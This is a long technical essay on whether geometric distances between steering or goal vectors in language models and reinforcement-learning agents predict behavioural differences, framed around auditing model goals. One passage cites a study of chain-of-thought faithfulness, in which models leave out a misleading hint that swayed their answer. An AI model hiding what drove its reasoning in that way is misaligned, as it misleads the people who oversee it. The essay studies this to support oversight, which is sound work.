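Layer 28 is close to the output, where one would expect activations to resemble answers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B reaches those answers. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 at layer 18 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. It does not rotate a position around the circle of months. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of an activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February, and copying in the other direction made it answer 14. They could not reliably find the circle for the answer at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

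A sum of 3 and a sum of 15 both mean March, but the model represents them differently at layer 18, and copying them into an addition problem produces different numbers. Two activations that lead to the same month can therefore be far apart at that layer. This is compatible with the earlier interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the circle at the token naming the first day or month. The model can use that circle to identify the month in the question without using it to calculate the answer.

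In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered at a much earlier layer, layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Equal steps around the weekday ring hardly changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activation at layer 28 was 3.7 times as sensitive to movement along the ring between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral-7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Steering at layer 28 produced the smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues had reported.

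At a late layer, distance along a curve can be roughly proportional to the change in the model's output, but at an early layer it can be far from proportional. Moving an early-layer activation all the way from Monday to Tuesday can still change the day the model acts on, but moving it a quarter of the way may have almost no effect. If goals behave similarly, a small change in a goal vector won't necessarily produce a small change in behavior.

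### The space between the days

Fitting a curve through the average activations for the seven days assumes that the points between them are meaningful. Gupta and colleagues looked for inputs that would produce activations at those points. Time of day seemed likely to work, since Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day toward the previous or the next one. But clock times moved activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved activations about as much as clock times did.

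They also steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same Euclidean distance off the ring, in a direction that separates early from late, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The change in predicted time depended far more on the direction of the move than on its length.

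Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved activations toward the centre of the ring, along the line joining it to one of the two days, and not along the arc between them. When the two days were equally likely, activations were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the day was certain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They acknowledge that weekdays are themselves discrete, and that a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently.

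In a further test with ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday varied by about 0.65 of the ring's radius from one text to another, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. When Gupta and colleagues substituted each of the seven days into the same text and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the variation fell to 0.23, so most of it came from the surrounding text shifting all seven days alike. This is another reason to build every goal vector from the same contexts.

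### Curved representations of beliefs

A continuous quantity is a fairer test of the curve than weekdays are. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution. The researchers treat these probabilities as the model's belief about where the numbers come from. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve.

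They then steered the model's belief from a mean of 300 toward 700. Steering along the straight line was meant to change only the mean, but it also made the output's standard deviation much too large by the time the mean reached 500. Along the curve, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100. They also tried to predict activations for new combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding a displacement for each, but the predictions failed away from the starting values. If goals combine in the same way, one cannot find the distance between two goals that differ in, for example, both caution and honesty by measuring a displacement for each and adding them.

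Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe for each mean and found that the cosine similarity between probes declined smoothly as the difference between their means grew. They could estimate the probe for an intermediate mean by interpolating between others, and reported the cosine similarity between the estimated and trained probes. An independent replication reproduced the curves, the steering results and the smooth decline, but its cosine similarities between estimated and trained probes were substantially lower, even with the original code. In the replication, the number of dimensions the probes occupied at the last layer also depended on the optimiser used to train them. The evidence that straight-line steering distorts the belief is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular cosine similarity between probes.

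### What a test with goals would need

In the weekday experiments, the vector for "Friday" is an average of the model's activations just before it answers "Friday". The vector represents an answer and is closely connected to the output, whereas a goal can influence thousands of different actions, many of which depend on the situation. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the outputs in their experiments display the concept directly, that they looked only at the next token, and that refusal, sycophancy and persuasion remain to be tested.

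The closest equivalent would use a family of goals that differ by degree. An experimenter could train or instruct an agent to weigh speed against safety at 21 settings, and compute a vector for each setting from the same situations. The experimenter should fit the curve to some of the settings and test it on the rest. They should also either recover the order of the settings from the activations or show that distance along the curve predicts behaviour better than the known difference between settings does. Ordering the goals by their measured behaviour and then using the curve to predict that behaviour would be circular.

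The experimenter should report both behavioural divergence over whole runs and distance along any output curve, since the two can disagree. Neighbouring settings should be checked separately, because a correlation over all pairs can be high even when the distances between neighbours don't match at all. Steering along the straight line and steering along the curve should change the same components of the activation, at both early and late layers.

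Many goals, such as helping a user, making money and keeping a secret, have no such order, so there is no obvious curve to draw through them. An auditor comparing a model before and after a change may have only two goal vectors, and any number of curves pass through two points. To choose between these curves, the auditor needs activations for goals in between, and the weekday results suggest that the model may not have any.

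## Steering experiments on vectors that point in different directions

An auditor with only two goal vectors can compute the cosine between them but cannot fit a curve through them. To test directly what that cosine means, an experimenter can add each vector to the same activations, let the model write, and compare the results. If two vectors at right angles change the model's behaviour in the same way, a large distance does not imply a large difference in behaviour. The vectors in these experiments stand for styles, traits and habits of reasoning, not for goals with a known reward function.

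### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that produce code

A 2024 experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model whose activations have 2,048 entries. The experimenter started with a vector of length 7 that, when added at layer 8, made the model answer a question unrelated to programming in Python code. To find each new vector, the experimenter used gradient descent to adjust a vector added at layer 8 until the layer 16 activations, averaged over the tokens of one prompt, matched those produced by the original vector. After every gradient step, the experimenter removed any component along the original vector or the vectors already found, so each new vector was at right angles to all the others.

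The search returned 1,558 vectors before the new ones shrank to zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python and occasionally in another language such as JavaScript. The experimenter also measured the KL divergence between the next-token distributions under each new vector and under the original. At the end of the search prompt, it stayed close to zero up to about the 700th vector. These vectors all have a cosine similarity of 0 with one another, the same as two unrelated directions.

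The new vectors had lengths of about 20, much longer than the original. The ones the experimenter scaled down to length 7 no longer produced code. The search put no penalty on length, so it may have found unnatural vectors that never appear in the model's own activations. One could check this by looking for the vectors in the model's activations while it writes code without steering. However, the vectors also worked on prompts that the search had not used, which would be unexpected if they only exploited a single input.

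A simple explanation needs only one effective direction. Suppose the tendency to write code depends on how far the added vector extends along some unit vector d. A vector of length L whose cosine with d is c then contributes cL. If k vectors are at right angles to one another, the squares of their cosines with d add up to at most 1, so if all the cosines equal c,

k c² ≤ 1

For 800 vectors, c can be at most 0.035, so a vector of length 20 contributes at most 0.7 along d. The original vector, which has length 7, would contribute 0.7 if its cosine with d were 0.1. If this explanation is right, all the vectors share a small component that produces the effect, and the angles between them come from their other components.

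This explanation also predicts that the average of several code vectors will produce code, because averaging preserves their common component along d. Instead, the average of the first 20 produced a refusal. Multiplying the average of n vectors by √n, which restores its length to about 20, made it produce code. So a vector's total length matters as well as its component along d, which a linear rule cannot explain.

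The search could select any direction that produced matching effects. It shows that vectors at right angles can have similar effects, but not that this happens often with vectors built by an ordinary method, such as a difference of averages.

### How distance changes from layer to layer

A reader of the experiment steered the model with these vectors on an everyday question about feeding a cat and recorded the activations at layer 16. The activations under different code vectors were nearly parallel, while those under random vectors were much less alike. Without this comparison, anisotropy could have explained the high cosines. The agreement is expected because the search was for vectors that matched at layer 16, but it means that the distance between two interventions depends on the layer at which one measures it.

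For example, suppose the layers in between turn an activation (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + h₂, 0.1(h₁ − h₂)). Adding (1, 0) at the earlier layer then adds (1, 0.1) at the later one, and adding (0, 1) adds (1, −0.1). The cosine similarity between the two vectors rises from 0 to 0.98 because the layers in between almost erase the difference between them.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, studied the same question with vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train a vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and repeated this for each layer. Vectors at many layers raised accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by similar amounts. As the shift caused by an early vector passed through the network, it soon became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers.

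Sinii and colleagues averaged the shift that each vector caused at the last layer. The averages for every starting layer except the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. Averaging removes variation between tokens, so it makes the shifts look more alike than they are on any one token. Even so, vectors that looked unrelated in the middle of the network had a large shared effect at the last layer.

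The vector trained at the last layer was the exception, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. It mostly raised the probability that the reply would begin with "To". Adding that word to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector one layer earlier also raised the probability of words for calculation and symbols that begin code comments. Two vectors can therefore improve the same score through different behaviour, and an experimenter who records only the score will count them as equivalent.

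Sinii and colleagues also looked for substitutes like those in the code experiment. They trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the original, but neither matched the original's performance. This suggests that substitutes are not available for every behaviour, although two attempts cannot rule out that one exists here. The result is compatible with the code experiment, since better reasoning may require more specific changes than a switch to Python does.

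Distances between goal vectors at an early layer can include differences that later layers discard. Distances near the output exclude those differences, but they reflect the next token more than the goal behind it. A comparison that holds at several layers would be more convincing than one at a single layer chosen because its cosine similarities looked right.

### Trait vectors with opposite directions

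Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents, because adding any vector from the null space to it doesn't change the output. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they built two vectors from the same 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. One was the difference between average activations, and the other was the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most.

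The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with each vector, scored the replies with separate classifiers and computed Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The absolute value of d never exceeded 0.26, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. In the most striking case, sentiment in Llama, the vectors point in largely opposite directions, but d was only 0.19.

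Two vectors that do nothing would also pass Venkatesh and Kurapath's test, so similar scores are evidence of similar effects only if steering changed the scores. They state that it did, and they plot scores at strengths from 0 to 3, but they give no effect size for steered replies against unsteered ones.

If v is a principal component, −v is an equally valid one, and the paper describes no rule for choosing between them. Choosing the other sign would change the cosine from −0.54 to 0.54. If both sentiment vectors made replies more positive, reversing the principal component should make replies more negative, so the vectors' equivalence would depend on an arbitrary choice of sign. If neither vector had much effect, the sign would make no difference. Reporting the scores for v, −v and no steering would show which is the case.

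In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to the steering vector and compared the sum with the steering vector alone. They do not report the steering vector's length. If it were 5, about half the length of a typical Llama activation, the sum and the steering vector would have a cosine similarity of 5/√26, or 0.98, so we would expect them to have similar effects. The average size of d over ten random vectors was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Chance alone would give about 0.11 with 100 independent replies per condition. But when they repeated the test on different kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute these larger values to noisy classifiers.

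A separate check on the logits used random vectors orthogonal to the steering vector and equal to it in length. Adding one moved the logits 85 to 105 percent as far as steering did in Qwen, and 54 to 84 percent as far in Llama. Vectors in the null space would not have moved the logits at all, so these vectors lay largely outside it.

Venkatesh and Kurapath count this check as evidence for equivalence because replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits even more. In Qwen, adding an orthogonal vector changed the logits 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as the random replacement did. But we would expect a similar ratio from the vectors' lengths alone, even without equivalence. If every vector has length L, the steering vector is L away from its sum with an orthogonal vector and about √2 L away from a random vector, so the ratio of the distances is about 0.71.

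Their estimate of the null space has a similar weakness. They counted the directions in which activations varied over 200 prompts, but 200 points can vary in at most 199 directions. Most of a 4,096-dimensional space would therefore appear unused, even if later layers responded to those directions. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the unused directions have no effect. The mathematical argument stands, but the experiments do not establish that trait vectors with a cosine of −0.54 have similar effects.

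### The same average effect on different prompts

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides better evidence because Braun measured each effect against the unsteered model. He used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, he built seven vectors from different kinds of prompt. Some prompts included an instruction, some included five examples, and some ended with the answer already filled in. A vector's effect is the change in the gap between the logit for the answer that shows the behaviour and the logit for the answer that does not.

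All seven kinds of vector widened this gap on average, and by similar amounts. Question sets that were easy to steer with one kind were usually easy to steer with the others. Yet the cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The lowest were between vectors from prompts with an answer filled in and vectors from prompts without one. Braun recorded the activation at the answer for the first kind of prompt and just before it for the second, so these cosines partly reflect where he took the reading. He suggests that the model is computing different things at those two points.

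The effects were much less alike on individual questions. The correlations across questions varied widely, and the vector built from five examples alone often correlated negatively with the others. These differences count towards behavioural divergence, which compares two systems in each situation before averaging. Suppose one vector widens the gap by 2 on half the questions and another widens it by 2 on the other half, and neither has any effect elsewhere. Both have an average effect of 1, but they differ by 2 on every question. Braun's low cosines may therefore reflect real differences in behaviour that don't show up in the averages.

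### What agreement between directions predicts

Braun also found a cosine that does predict behaviour. A difference of averages is the average of the individual differences between paired examples. When the cosines between these individual differences and their average were higher, steering had larger effects and pushed fewer questions the wrong way. The share of questions that moved the wrong way ranged from 3 percent in some sets to 50 percent in others.

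The lengths of the vectors reflect the same agreement. If s is the average of the individual differences Δ, and θ is the angle between Δ and s, then

‖s‖ = average of ‖Δ‖ cos θ

When the individual differences all have the same length, their average cosine with the average difference s is ‖s‖ divided by that length. Braun reports that the individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the sets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. This formula gives average cosines of roughly 0.5 for the easiest sets and below 0.25 for the hardest, where the individual differences mostly cancelled when averaged.

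This cosine compares examples of one behaviour, so it indicates how well a single direction represents that behaviour, not how far that behaviour is from another. Braun adds that the link between agreement and successful steering is a correlation, and that a consistent internal representation might cause both. For goals, low agreement between examples would be a reason not to interpret any distance based on their average.

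Cosine tracks the results of steering more directly when it is used to compare different emotions. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studies a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. The paper built a direction for each emotion from five of ten speakers and compared it with the directions built from the other five. The two directions for anger had a cosine of 0.65, while anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60. The two for happiness had a cosine of 0.60, while happiness and surprise had a cosine of 0.59. For sadness, the cosine between the two directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the closest other emotion. The size of this gap separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not.

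As with goal vectors, a cosine of 0.60 between the vectors for two emotions is hard to interpret without the cosine between two vectors for the same emotion. Roughly a third of the apparent similarity came from using the same speakers for both emotions.

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) found steering vectors that pointed in similar directions but had little effect. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. They built steering vectors to make the models mention it more often. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from three sets of questions and from all three combined had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, while random directions would have cosines of about 0.02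 or less. But steering barely changed how often the model mentioned the hint on two of the sets, and changed it by only 5 percentage points on the third.

This is compatible with Braun's result, because two vectors can point in a similar direction even if steering along it does not change the model's behavior. The comparison also mixes layers, because Nguyen and colleagues chose a layer separately for each vector. Only one of the six cosines compares vectors from the same layer. They argue that vectors from different layers are comparable because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Sinii and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. They found that the shift from an early layer's vector soon diverged in direction from the later layers' own vectors.

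The choice of layer can change the cosines a good deal. When Nguyen and colleagues built vectors for four different hints from template text at one common layer, the average cosine in each of the three models was between 0.71 and 0.88. When they used the models' own reasoning and separately chosen layers, the cosines ranged from −0.84 to 0.82. The two sets of vectors also differ in their source text, so the layers may not explain all of the change.

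The same study also has an example of the opposite, in which nearly orthogonal vectors seem to do the same thing. Vectors trained by gradient descent had cosines within 0.04 of zero with vectors built as differences of averages at the same layer, and the two kinds had comparable effects. But Nguyen and colleagues computed these cosines on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where even the largest model mentioned the hint only 6 points more often, give or take 9. The effect was clear on MMLU, a broader set of exam questions, where all four methods of building the vector raised the same model's rate by 24 to 28 points.

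It is unclear how much even that effect depends on the vectors' direction. On MMLU, the increase was 28, 26 and 28 points for vectors of length 2.5, 5 and 7.5, although steering effects normally grow with vector length. The model was Gemma-3 12B, whose activations had a length of about 40,000 at the layers that Sadeghi and Becker measured. If they are anywhere near as long at the layers used here, the added vectors were tiny by comparison. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show whether the direction of the original vectors mattered.

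### Equal lengths with unequal effects

Conversely, equal distances in activation space can have very unequal effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models with vectors for about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness and initiative. Another language model then scored the replies for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. When steering one behaviour significantly changed another, the typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

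This seems to conflict with Venkatesh and Kurapath's finding that a random orthogonal vector changed Qwen's logits about as much as steering did. But a random vector can change many probabilities without consistently favouring any trait, so it can change the output as much as steering does and still have a different effect on recognisable behaviour. Anyone who compares a distance between goals with behavioural divergence therefore has to decide whether to count the total change in the output or the change in recognisable behaviour.

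The effect of a displacement also depends on where it starts. In 2024, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* described an early example, regions of activation space within which movement barely changes the model's output. Moving from one prompt's activation to another's usually crossed only one boundary between regions, although hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates switched on or off along the way. Dissimilar prompts lay in different regions. If a boundary lies 3 units along a line, moving from 0 to 2 changes almost nothing, while moving the same distance from 2 to 4 changes a great deal. This may also be why shortening the code vectors from 20 to 7 removed their effect entirely instead of just weakening it.

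*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also finds that a model's output is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. The experimenters disturbed different parts of the residual stream once, about an eighth of the way through the network, and measured the resulting KL divergence in the next-token distribution. Fully randomising the four dimensions most closely tied to the prediction had about as much effect as changing only the magnitudes in thousands of others. Those other dimensions mattered together, though each had little effect alone. Later layers partly repaired the damage to the parts with few dimensions, so the immediate change in output does not reliably predict behaviour over a long reply.

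### Orthogonal and independent directions

Changing a model's activations along one direction can alter the behaviour associated with another, even when the two directions are orthogonal. Orthogonality is easy to confuse with independence because many methods treat a cosine of 0 as a sign that two features are unrelated.

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare the components, or latents, that sparse autoencoders learn. Each latent has a direction and a strength that varies with the input. Two latents can be similar in their directions, in the inputs that activate them, or in how removing them changes the output. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the first two kinds of similarity do not constrain each other. Two latents can share a direction and never be active together, or be orthogonal and always active together.

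For small changes, they relate the similarity of two latents' effects to the other properties. If the later layers act as a fixed matrix J,

similarity of effects = ρ × cos(Jd₁, Jd₂)

where ρ measures how much the two latents are active together, from 0 to 1. The formula contains the angle between the directions after the later layers have transformed them, not the original angle. Suppose the output is simply the sum of the two coordinates. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but both raise the output by 1, so latents with these directions have identical effects whenever they are equally active. If two latents with the same direction never activate on the same input, then ρ is 0, and so is the similarity of their effects.

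The factor ρ has a counterpart for goals. Two goals might have parallel vectors but never influence the same decision, because one affects the model when money is at stake and the other when a user is in distress. These cases are mathematically possible, but the paper's experiments compare when latents are active, not what they do to the output, so they do not establish how often such cases occur in trained models.

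Ong and colleagues cite work on personality traits in which making the steering vectors orthogonal did not stop them from interfering with one another. They also found that steering toward one behaviour often affects a second behaviour differently from how steering toward the second affects the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour had a significant effect on the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases.

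Steering toward one behaviour can raise a second even though steering toward the second lowers the first, because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction that detects it. Suppose the steering vectors for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the strength of each behaviour is the dot product of the model's activation with (1, −2) for A and (1, 0) for B. Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1. Steering toward A also raises B by 1, but steering toward B changes A by 1 − 2 = −1. The cosine between the steering vectors is 0.71 in either order, so no rule based on it alone can predict both effects.

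### How well cosine predicts a vector's effects

Across all pairs of behaviours, Ong and colleagues found that the raw cosine between steering vectors explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects. The best of several variants explained 23 percent. Whitening worked best for the two Gemma models and raw cosine for Qwen2.5-7B, so a researcher would have to measure the side effects first to know which to use.

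Asymmetry is less of a problem for comparing goals than for forecasting side effects, because behavioural divergence measured with the Hellinger distance is symmetric, as cosine is. Comparing goals requires knowing whether two vectors with a high cosine change the model's overall behaviour in similar ways. One of the study's reference methods comes close to testing this. For each steering vector, Ong and colleagues found the vector with the highest cosine to it and used that neighbour's measured side effects as the forecast. The table gives the average rank correlation between the forecast and measured effects of a new vector.

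| Forecast from | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the written descriptions | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Cosine with each affected behaviour's vector | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Average effects of all other vectors | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Measured effects of the nearest vector by cosine | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Agreement between two halves of the data | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

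The nearest vector gave a much better forecast than the average of all the others, so a high cosine carries information about what a vector will do. The forecast still matched the data much less closely than two halves of the data matched each other. The descriptions predicted almost nothing, which suggests the information comes from the model's geometry and not just from behaviours with similar names.

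Part of this success may come from a single axis, running from short replies to long and elaborate ones, that accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in the side effects. A neighbour on the same side of that axis would share many of the new vector's side effects even if it resembled the vector in no other way. Removing the axis before comparing neighbours would show how much cosine adds beyond it. The test also used the nearest neighbour, which is the most favourable case for cosine, so it doesn't show whether a pair of vectors at a cosine of 0.2 differs more in behaviour than a pair at 0.4.

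Cosine may or may not be useful for predicting the overall pattern, but it did not reliably predict how steering changed refusals, which an auditor might care about. Practitioners sometimes compare a steering vector with the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, and take a low cosine to mean that steering won't affect refusals. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that cosine and the measured change in refusals.

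## Agents whose goals are known to the experimenter

Most of the steering experiments so far have used styles and traits, for which nobody can write down the correct behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes the reward function, so an experimenter can work out the best policy for each of two goals, count the situations in which the policies differ, and compare that count with the distance between the vectors that specify the goals. The goals in this research are simple, such as reaching a square in a maze.

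### Rewards as weighted sums of features

Suppose the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features, r = w · φ. The features φ record what happened, such as whether the agent picked up an apple or a coin, and the weights w give the value of each, so w is itself a goal vector. Let ψ be the expected discounted total of the features under a policy, so the policy's value is w · ψ.

Now suppose the true weights are w but the agent acts on w′. Let ψ belong to the best policy for w and ψ′ to the best policy for w′. The agent loses

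w · ψ − w · ψ′ = (w − w′) · (ψ − ψ′) + w′ · (ψ − ψ′)

The last term cannot be positive, because no policy beats ψ′ under the weights w′. The term before it is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, and ψ − ψ′ is at most twice as long as the longest ψ that any policy can achieve. Therefore

loss ≤ 2 × (largest ‖ψ‖) × ‖w − w′‖

If two reward weight vectors are close, an agent that acts on the wrong one can lose only a little reward. But agents with those weights may still behave differently. For example, suppose an agent chooses once between two options with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). An agent with weights (0.51, 0.49) chooses the first option and an agent with weights (0.49, 0.51) chooses the second, although the vectors are only 0.03 apart. Agents with weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4) both choose the first option, although their vectors are 0.57 apart.

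These agents always take the better option, however small its advantage. Many other agents take each option with a probability proportional to exp(value / τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. The table compares the two pairs of goals.

| | (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.999 | 0.83 |
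| Loss from acting on the second weights when the first are true | 0.02 | 0 |
| Hellinger distance, always taking the better option | 1 | 0 |
| Hellinger distance, τ = 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Hellinger distance, τ = 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

With the same goal vectors, both representational distances rank the pairs incorrectly for an agent that maximises sharply and correctly for one with τ = 0.1, so the test result can depend on how strongly the agent maximises.

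An agent that is nearly indifferent between two options may be choosing between things that matter a great deal to other people. The loss of 0.02 is small, but the bound measures it by the agent's own true weights. For someone who cares only about the second feature, changing the agent's weights by 0.03 changes the outcome from 0 to 1.

### Successor features

In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) call ψ the successor features of a policy. An agent that has learned them can evaluate the policy under any new weights with a single dot product. If it has stored several policies, it can evaluate all of them this way on a new task and, in each state, take the action with the highest value under any of them.

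For this agent they prove a version of the bound above. Apart from a term for errors in the learned values, the loss is at most

(2 / (1 − γ)) × (largest ‖φ‖) × (distance from w to the nearest stored weights)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because features can add up to that many times their length over a discounted lifetime, so the guarantee gets weaker as the agent looks further ahead. With γ = 0.99 and features of length 1, weights that are 0.03 apart could reduce the agent's discounted reward by nearly 6, out of a maximum of about 71 for an agent with weights of (0.51, 0.49).

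Barreto and colleagues suggest using the distance between weights to decide when a new task is different enough to need its own stored policy. This use is sound because the bound covers exactly the loss from reusing stored policies on a new task. They also note that the features determine whether tasks with nearby weights lead to similar policies, and they leave open how to choose features that make this happen.

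In one of their experiments, the distances between weight vectors carry no information. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of 12 targets, and the agent trained on only four of them. Each target's weight vector had a 1 in its own position and 0 in the other 11. Any two vectors were therefore √2 apart with a cosine similarity of 0, whether their targets were neighbours or on opposite sides of the workspace. The agent still got better at reaching the other eight targets as it learned the four, because the features were the negative distances from the arm to each target and so contained the geometry missing from the weights.

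A better distance combines the two. Instead of comparing w with w′, one can compare the rewards they produce and take the root-mean-square difference over a stated set of steps:

√( average of ((w − w′) · φ)² )

The rewards for two targets 1 cm apart never differ by more than 1 cm, wherever the arm is, while those for targets 40 cm apart can differ by up to 40 cm. Rescaling the features and adjusting the weights to compensate doesn't change this distance. But it compares rewards, and two very different reward functions can favour the same policy.

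### Goal vectors computed from any reward

Designers can also let a network learn how to use a goal vector. Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value function approximators in 2015. Barreto and colleagues describe these as value functions that take a representation of the goal as an additional input. Such a network is trained to predict values correctly for each goal, but this training does not directly require similar goals to have nearby vectors. That fits the finding that random goal codes worked as well as learned ones in one set of agents.

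The forward-backward method in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* is more explicit about what the goal vector means. The agent first explores without any reward. It learns a forward vector F(s, a, z) for each state, action and goal vector z, and a backward vector B(s, a) for each state and action. Training aims for

M(s₀, a₀, s, a) = ( F(s₀, a₀, z) · B(s, a) ) ρ(s, a)

where M is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit state s and take action a, if it starts with action a₀ in state s₀ and then follows the policy for z. The factor ρ(s, a) is the share of the training data with that state and action. The policy for z takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z) · z.

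When someone specifies a reward r, the agent computes its goal vector as an average over the training data:

z = average of r(s, a) B(s, a)

The value of an action is the sum of expected visits times rewards, which equals F(s, a, z) · z by the two formulas. The policy therefore always takes the action with the highest value under that same policy, which makes it optimal. When the goal is to reach one place, z is that place's backward vector, up to a scale factor that does not affect the best policy.

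In one example, an agent on a ring of squares can move left, move right or stay, and each goal is to reach one of the squares. The paper proves that two-dimensional goal vectors are enough for this task if they are spaced evenly around a circle. On a ring of nine squares, the distances between these vectors compare with the policies as follows.

| Steps between the two targets | Distance between goal vectors | Squares where the best moves differ |
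|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 3 of 9 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 5 of 9 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 9 of 9 |

If the agent is equally likely to be on any square, distance in activation space ranks the pairs of goals in the same order as the difference in behaviour does. The distance isn't proportional to that difference, because it is measured straight across the circle rather than around it.

The task does not require this arrangement. The paper also proves that one can multiply every backward vector by an invertible matrix and adjust the forward vectors without changing any policy. If we stretch the first coordinate of the ring tenfold, the neighbouring squares 0 and 1 end up 2.43 apart, while squares 2 and 7, which are four steps apart, stay 1.97 apart. When the task is to reach a single state, even an arbitrary set of distinct goal vectors will work, because the forward vectors can encode the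 right move for each one. The paper does not establish that training would find such an arbitrary solution.

To limit this freedom, the training procedure includes a penalty that pushes the backward vectors toward a standard form, in which their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal average squares over the data. Only rotations remain free, and they don't affect distances. In this form, the distance between two goal vectors equals the root-mean-square difference between their reward functions, after discarding whatever part of those functions the backward vectors cannot represent.

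Distances between forward vectors come closer to measuring differences in behaviour. If training is perfect and the backward vectors are in standard form, the distance between F(s, a, z) and F(s, a, z′) is the root-mean-square difference between how often the two policies visit each state, relative to the training data. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes neither the exact forward vectors nor the best policy. It does change the goal vector z, so two versions of the same goal can have identical forward vectors even when their goal vectors are far apart. An experimenter who has access to both kinds of vector should compare the forward vectors.

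Trained agents only approximate these properties. Zheng and colleagues show that an exact representation for every possible reward needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. With fewer, the error in the predicted value of the best policy can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. They also find no guarantee that the standard training procedure converges, because the forward vectors and the policy depend on each other. In small test problems, their simplified method, which learns the vectors for one fixed policy, came about 100,000 times closer to its target vectors.

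When z has too few dimensions, two different goals can be at distance zero. The method assigns the zero vector to any reward that is uncorrelated with the backward vectors, so two rewards that differ only by such a component get the same z. The agent then behaves identically for both, because z is the only information it receives about the goal. A distance of zero is therefore reliable evidence of identical behaviour in this agent, even if the designer intended two different goals. The same inference fails for a language model's average activation, because the model can read its instructions again at every step.

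Adding the goal vectors of two target places produces an agent that goes to whichever place is nearer. The midpoint between the vectors is half of that sum, so it also specifies a sensible goal, which is to go to the nearer place rather than stop halfway between the two.

### Training a distance to match behaviour

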